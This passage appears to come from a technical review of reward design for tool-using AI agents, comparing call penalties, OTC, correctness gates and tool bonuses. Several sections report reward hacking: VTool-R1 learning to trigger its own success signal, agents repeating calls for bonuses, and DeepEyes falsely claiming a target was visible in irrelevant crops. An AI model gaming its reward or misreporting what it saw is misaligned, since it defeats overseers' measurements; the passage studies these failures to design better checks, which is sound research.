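In the search example, setting η to 1 doubles the break-even penalty to 0.30 per call. The same derivation suggests why an agent that has stopped using its tools may not start again. When tool attempts earn less than direct answers, their average advantage under GRPO is

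−(share of attempts that answer directly) × (gap in average reward)

With a gap of 0.1, this is −0.02 when 20% of attempts answer directly and −0.09 when 90% do. Training therefore discourages each tool attempt more strongly as they become rarer. *Learning When Not to Act* (2026) warns against strong penalties early in training, because an agent may learn to avoid tools before it learns when they help.

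*Learning When to Use Tools*, a student project by Srinivasan at Stanford University, tested seven penalties in a small simulation called MultiToolEnv. The agent was a network of about 6,000 parameters, not a language model. It chose between thinking, calculating, looking up a fact and answering. Without tools, it could solve 90% of easy tasks, 50% of medium ones and 10% of hard ones. The right tools raised all three to about 100%.

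| Penalty per call | Accuracy | Calls per easy task | Calls per medium task | Calls per hard task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.8% | 1.27 | 1.30 | 1.29 |
| 0.10 | 97.5% | 0 | 1.29 | 1.29 |
| 0.30 | 92.5% | 0 | 0.71 | 1.16 |
| 0.50 | 72.7% | 0 | 0 | 0.68 |
| 1.00 | 53.5% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The break-even rule predicts these numbers well. Tools add 0.9 to the success rate on hard tasks, so at a penalty of 0.50 per call, one call is worth making but two are not. About 70% of the tasks needed only one call, and the agent averaged 0.68 calls per hard task. At a penalty of 1.00, it never used a tool, and its accuracy was what it could achieve without tools.

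Srinivasan identifies 0.10 as the best penalty, but the score used to choose it also subtracts 0.1 per call, so a penalty near 0.10 was almost certain to score best. *Act Wisely* (2026) provides better evidence that a small incentive for efficiency can help. It trains a model that works with images, optimising efficiency separately from accuracy. Performance rose as the weight on efficiency increased to 0.15, then fell at higher weights.

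### The fewest calls among correct answers

Wang, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Acting Less is Reasoning More! Teaching Model to Act Efficiently*, replace the fixed price with a comparison between correct attempts at the same question. Their method, OTC (optimal tool call-controlled policy optimisation), multiplies correctness by a tool score:

reward = correctness × tool score

Let m be the number of calls in the episode and n the fewest calls in any correct attempt at that question so far. In the GRPO version, the tool score simplifies to

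sin(π × m ÷ (m + n)) if n is above 0

cos(π × m ÷ (2m + c)) if n is 0

where c is the cap on calls. With a cap of 4, a correct answer earns:

| Calls made | If the fewest is 0 | If the fewest is 1 | If the fewest is 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | – | – |
| 1 | 0.87 | 1 | – |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.87 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.59 | 0.71 | 0.95 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.87 |

Wang and colleagues multiplied a reward for answering correctly by a reward for making fewer tool calls, so a wrong answer earned nothing. When they added the two rewards instead, the agent raised its total by making fewer calls without answering correctly.

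Multiplication also preserves useful searches better than a fixed penalty does. In the search example, the average reward is 0.70 × 0.71 = 0.50 with two searches and 0.40 from memory, so the agent should still search. It would skip a single search that raised accuracy from 62% to 70%, because the average reward would fall from 0.62 to 0.70 × 0.87 = 0.61.

A lucky guess can still distort the score by setting n to 0 for that question. *Translate-R1* (2026), which trains models to decide when to use a translation tool, criticises OTC for rewarding correct answers reached without comprehension. It instead penalises tool calls only when several attempts without the tool have succeeded. A model guessing among four options has a 90% chance of being right at least once in eight attempts, but only an 11% chance of being right four or more times.

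Wang and colleagues evaluate OTC with a measure they call tool productivity:

tool productivity = correct answers ÷ total tool calls

Productivity has the same weakness as precision, since an agent can improve it by not searching. One 7-billion-parameter model trained without search answered 27.0% of Natural Questions correctly. If it added a pointless search to one question in ten, its productivity would be 2.70 correct answers per search, six times the best OTC result on that dataset. Productivity should therefore be reported alongside accuracy.

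This table compares agents trained with Search-R1's answer-based reward and with OTC. HotpotQA consists of questions that combine two facts.

| Model and algorithm | Accuracy, Natural Questions | Calls | Accuracy, HotpotQA | Calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, PPO | 40.3% to 35.5% | 1.74 to 1.01 | 27.9% to 26.0% | 1.72 to 1.03 |
| 3B, GRPO | 40.4% to 44.4% | 1.43 to 1.01 | 31.2% to 36.5% | 1.80 to 1.39 |
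| 7B, PPO | 44.9% to 44.6% | 3.28 to 1.04 | 38.0% to 38.3% | 3.74 to 1.46 |
| 7B, GRPO | 39.9% to 44.4% | 1.70 to 0.99 | 34.1% to 36.6% | 2.11 to 1.01 |

The number of calls fell in every run. Accuracy stayed about the same or improved in all but the first, where productivity on Natural Questions rose by 51% but accuracy fell by 4.8 points. *Acting Less is Reasoning More! Teaching Language Model to Act Efficiently*, the later conference version, describes accuracy in its abstract as comparable "especially for the larger models".

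The 3B PPO agent also seems to have stopped adjusting its searches to the question. On five further test sets it averaged between 1.01 and 1.05 calls, even on MuSiQue, where one search is rarely enough. It was less accurate than the Search-R1 agent on four of the five and equal on the fifth. The 7B PPO agent averaged about 1.1 calls on the two sets of mostly single-fact questions and 1.8 to 1.9 on the three multi-step sets, and it was more accurate than its Search-R1 counterpart on all five. Both PPO agents averaged about one call on Natural Questions, so this difference between them would not have been visible from that dataset alone.

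The reward may not explain all of the fall in calls, because Wang and colleagues also changed the search prompt to ask the model to make every call count. The reward's effect on accuracy is even less certain. Doubling the whole reward, which doesn't change which behaviour scores best, cut the 7B PPO agent's accuracy on Natural Questions from 44.6% to 35.4%, so the training itself seems quite sensitive.

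### Charging only for surplus calls

A precision term, such as the one in F1, penalises only calls the task didn't need, and this was enough to prevent excessive calls in the chemistry experiment. *SFT or RL for Tool-Calling Agents?* (2026) uses a simpler penalty of 0.1 for each call beyond the number in the gold chain. An agent that makes the three needed calls and two extra ones scores 0.8 under this rule and 0.75 under F1.

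Both rewards need a gold call chain for every training question, and both can penalise an agent for finding a better chain. If the gold chain has four calls and the agent gets the right answer with two of them, its F1 is 67%. *Masked Diffusion Language Agents for Tool-Integrated Chemical Reasoning* (2026) avoids this in evaluation by treating a correct answer with fewer calls as valid and more efficient, and uses the gold calls only as an additional diagnostic.

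The penalty can also be too large. *Visual Reasoning through Tool-supervised Reinforcement Learning* rewards an agent for zooming in on the right part of an image and penalises it for including any area outside the target. Cutting the weight of that penalty from 1 to 0.1 raised accuracy on a visual search test from 42.9% to 46.3%, and raised calls per question from 2.13 to 3.20. The agent apparently needed to look around before it found the target, much as an agent does in an unfamiliar database.

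When there is no gold chain to compare against, a language model can judge whether each call was necessary. Yang and colleagues used such a judge to penalise needless searches. They define a call as necessary if a competent model couldn't answer the question without that tool, and they give no bonus for necessary calls, to avoid encouraging unnecessary ones. The judge is given the question, the type of tool and the input, but not the earlier calls, so it can't detect repeats.

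Rewarding an agent for having a sensible purpose for each call isn't enough either. One version of the reward in *Making Every Tool Call Count* checked only whether the goal the agent stated before a call suited the task. That agent made 5.36 calls per question, and its average score on search questions fell to 34.6. When the reward also included terms for obtaining new information and not repeating a goal, the agent scored 59.4 with less than a third as many calls.

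Another option is to reward coverage but make the answer matter more. *ParaAgent* (2026) gives up to 0.1 for finding the reference tools and 0.4 for running them successfully, but an episode without an answer receives −0.5, which would cancel the whole coverage reward. The chemistry agent that called every tool and never answered would therefore have gained nothing. The reward has no precision term, so an agent that did the task and then made extra calls would not be penalised for them.

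### Rewarding behaviour only when the answer is right

Verma responded to the one-query agent by multiplying the behavioural terms by a "gate" that depends on correctness:

reward = F1 + gate × (w₁ × grounding − w₂ × cost − w₃ × redundancy − w₄ × malformed calls)

gate = F1 × σ(F1), where σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ˣ)

F1 here is the overlap between the agent's answer and the reference answer.

| F1 of the answer | Gate |
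|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.311 |
| 1 | 0.731 |

An agent now gets no reward for a tidy search that ends in a wrong answer. If four attempts at a question are all wrong, all four score 0, and training no longer favours the one with a single query. The gate also removes the penalties when the answer is wrong, so an agent that would be wrong anyway can search up to its cap without losing reward. That may be useful on hard questions, where the agent needs to explore, but it leaves no protection against flooding on those questions.

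Large penalties could make the reward fall as F1 rises, because the gate applies more of the penalty to a more accurate answer. The reward rises with F1 as long as the behavioural terms add up to more than about −1.08.

Verma prefers a smooth gate to an on–off switch partly because it keeps the reward differentiable. Differentiability matters little under GRPO, which uses the reward's value without differentiating it. The better argument for a smooth gate is that it gives a nearly correct answer some credit for good searching.

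The evidence for the gate is weaker than the argument for it. When Verma later removed the gate, the agent got worse but didn't collapse, so the ungated reward may not fully explain the earlier collapse. Verma ranks a gate with a constant weight as the worst of the structural variants, but publishes no accuracy figures for these comparisons. Accuracy also varied so much between random seeds that single runs couldn't rank the variants reliably.

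The gated agent's best average on the standardised test was 28.2%, while the ungated agent reached about 26.8% before it declined. If the two tests are comparable, the gate's main benefit may be preventing a decline. The failure of OTC's additive version independently supports tying behavioural terms to correctness, although Wang and colleagues mention the failure only briefly and give no figures.

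A gate also can't help an agent that is nearly always wrong. If 2% of attempts succeed and there is no partial credit, 85% of groups of eight attempts contain no correct answer. Those groups provide no signal about either the answer or the behaviour. For such an agent, Verma recommends starting with worked examples, partial credit or easier questions.

### A bonus for using the tool

The reward from DeepEyes uses the same condition to encourage calls instead of limiting them. Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepEyes*, trained a model to zoom in on parts of an image, and paid a bonus only if the answer was correct and the model had zoomed at least once:

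reward = accuracy + format + (tool bonus, if the answer is correct)

They compared it with other training by testing on V\*, a test about small objects in large photographs, and on two versions of HR-Bench, which uses very high-resolution images.

| Training | V\* | HR-Bench 4K | HR-Bench 8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.2% | 68.8% | 65.3% |
| Text reasoning only, no tool | 88.5% | 75.4% | 60.8% |
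| Tool available, no bonus | 87.4% | 53.4% | 55.4% |
| Bonus whether or not the answer is correct | 87.4% | 72.1% | 71.8% |
| Bonus for correct answers only | 90.1% | 75.1% | 72.6% |

Without a bonus, the model soon stopped zooming. But it also scored 15 points below the untrained model on HR-Bench 4K, so something else probably went wrong in that run. The model trained without a tool is a fairer comparison, and the model trained with the conditional bonus clearly outscores it only on HR-Bench 8K. Giving the bonus only for correct answers raised scores by 0.8 to 3.0 points over the unconditional bonus. The 2.7-point gain on V\* amounts to five of its 191 questions.

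Later results for this kind of bonus are less favourable. When *Visual Reasoning through Tool-supervised Reinforcement Learning* added it to an answer reward, scores rose on four of eleven tests and fell on seven. *VTool-R1* (2025) also tested an extra reward for successful tool use that led to a correct answer, but the model learned to trigger the "success" signal.

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Think with Images Faithfully via Adaptive Data Selection*, tested whether DeepEyes used the image regions it zoomed in on. The model called its zoom tool on over 94% of questions, but access to the tool lowered its accuracy on V\* and added only 1.4 points on HR-Bench 8K. When they replaced its first crop with a random one that didn't contain the target, the model's output described the target as visible 98.8% of the time.

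They also repeated the DeepEyes training and tested the model during it. Its accuracy on V\* without the tool rose from 71.9% to 83.3%, while its false claims about wrong crops rose from 51.7% to 100%. As the model got better at answering without the tool, it could collect the bonus on more questions with a crop it didn't need. *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?* suggests a more targeted reward, for calls that correct an answer the model would otherwise get wrong.

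Zhao and colleagues instead choose training questions on which the correct crop helps the current model, and add a reward for answering correctly without the tool when the model can reliably do so. When they used this reward without selecting questions, tool use fell below 1% by step 24. With the selection, the agent still used the tool in 88.8% of training responses at the end.

The full method correctly recognised whether the target was in the crop 94.5% of the time, compared with 91.9% without either the selection or the reward and 51.9% without an initial 1,000 worked examples. Most of the improvement in reading the crops therefore seems to have come from the examples, some of which showed how to recover from a crop that missed the target.

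### When the measure becomes the target

The main objection to all these rewards is that a measure no longer detects gaming once training optimises it, an instance of Goodhart's law. For example, in Srinivasan's simulation, one reward gave the agent 0.1 for each call of a type that suited the task. The agent learned to repeat such calls and averaged 8.1 per episode, though an efficient agent needed about one. Its accuracy was 98.0%, and its rate of unnecessary calls was 0, evidently because repeats weren't counted as unnecessary.

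A language-model example is CodeV, which learned to zoom with a reward for choosing the correct region. The reward improved where the model looked but did not make it report what was there. When Zhao and colleagues gave it a crop that contained the target, it answered that the target was not visible 87.9% of the time. It should still score well on any measure of whether its calls were well aimed.

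Using the same formula for training and evaluation makes this problem harder to notice. *SFT or RL for Tool-Calling Agents?* does this to guarantee that the reward and the metric agree. This helps check whether training worked as intended, but it can't reveal a flaw in the formula. Verma also uses the same behavioural signals for rewards and audits, which is how the one-query agent could look well grounded while its accuracy fell.

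A measure keeps some of its value as evidence when it becomes part of the reward. A rise in calls despite a penalty is stronger evidence of a problem than a rise without a penalty. A low count is what the penalty was meant to produce, so it needs support from measures that training didn't optimise.

| Term in the reward | Result that becomes weak evidence | Check to keep out of training |
|---|---|---|
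| Fixed price per call | A low number of calls | Accuracy on questions that need several searches |
| OTC's tool score | High tool productivity | Whether harder questions still get more calls |
| F1 against gold calls | High precision and recall | Whether the agent reacts when its results change |
| Verma's gated terms | Good grounding and few repeats in correct episodes | The same measures in wrong episodes |
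| Bonus for correct answers with a call | A high share of questions with a call | Accuracy with and without the tool |

Evaluators can preserve some independent evidence by keeping such checks out of training. For example, the 7B OTC agents' accuracy and number of calls on other test sets showed that the fall in calls hadn't come from guessing. *Making Every Tool Call Count* goes further with a blinded audit of 100 cases, labelled for correctness, necessary calls and type of failure. The researchers didn't use the audit to adjust the reward or choose a model.

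A team that trains twenty agents and releases the one with the best audit score is also optimising for the audit, though less strongly than if it had trained on it. Developers who change the reward after each failed audit gradually do the same, so they need fresh questions and sometimes a new kind of test. An audit of 100 cases has a margin of error of up to 10 percentage points, so it can catch a failure like CodeV's but not a small decline.
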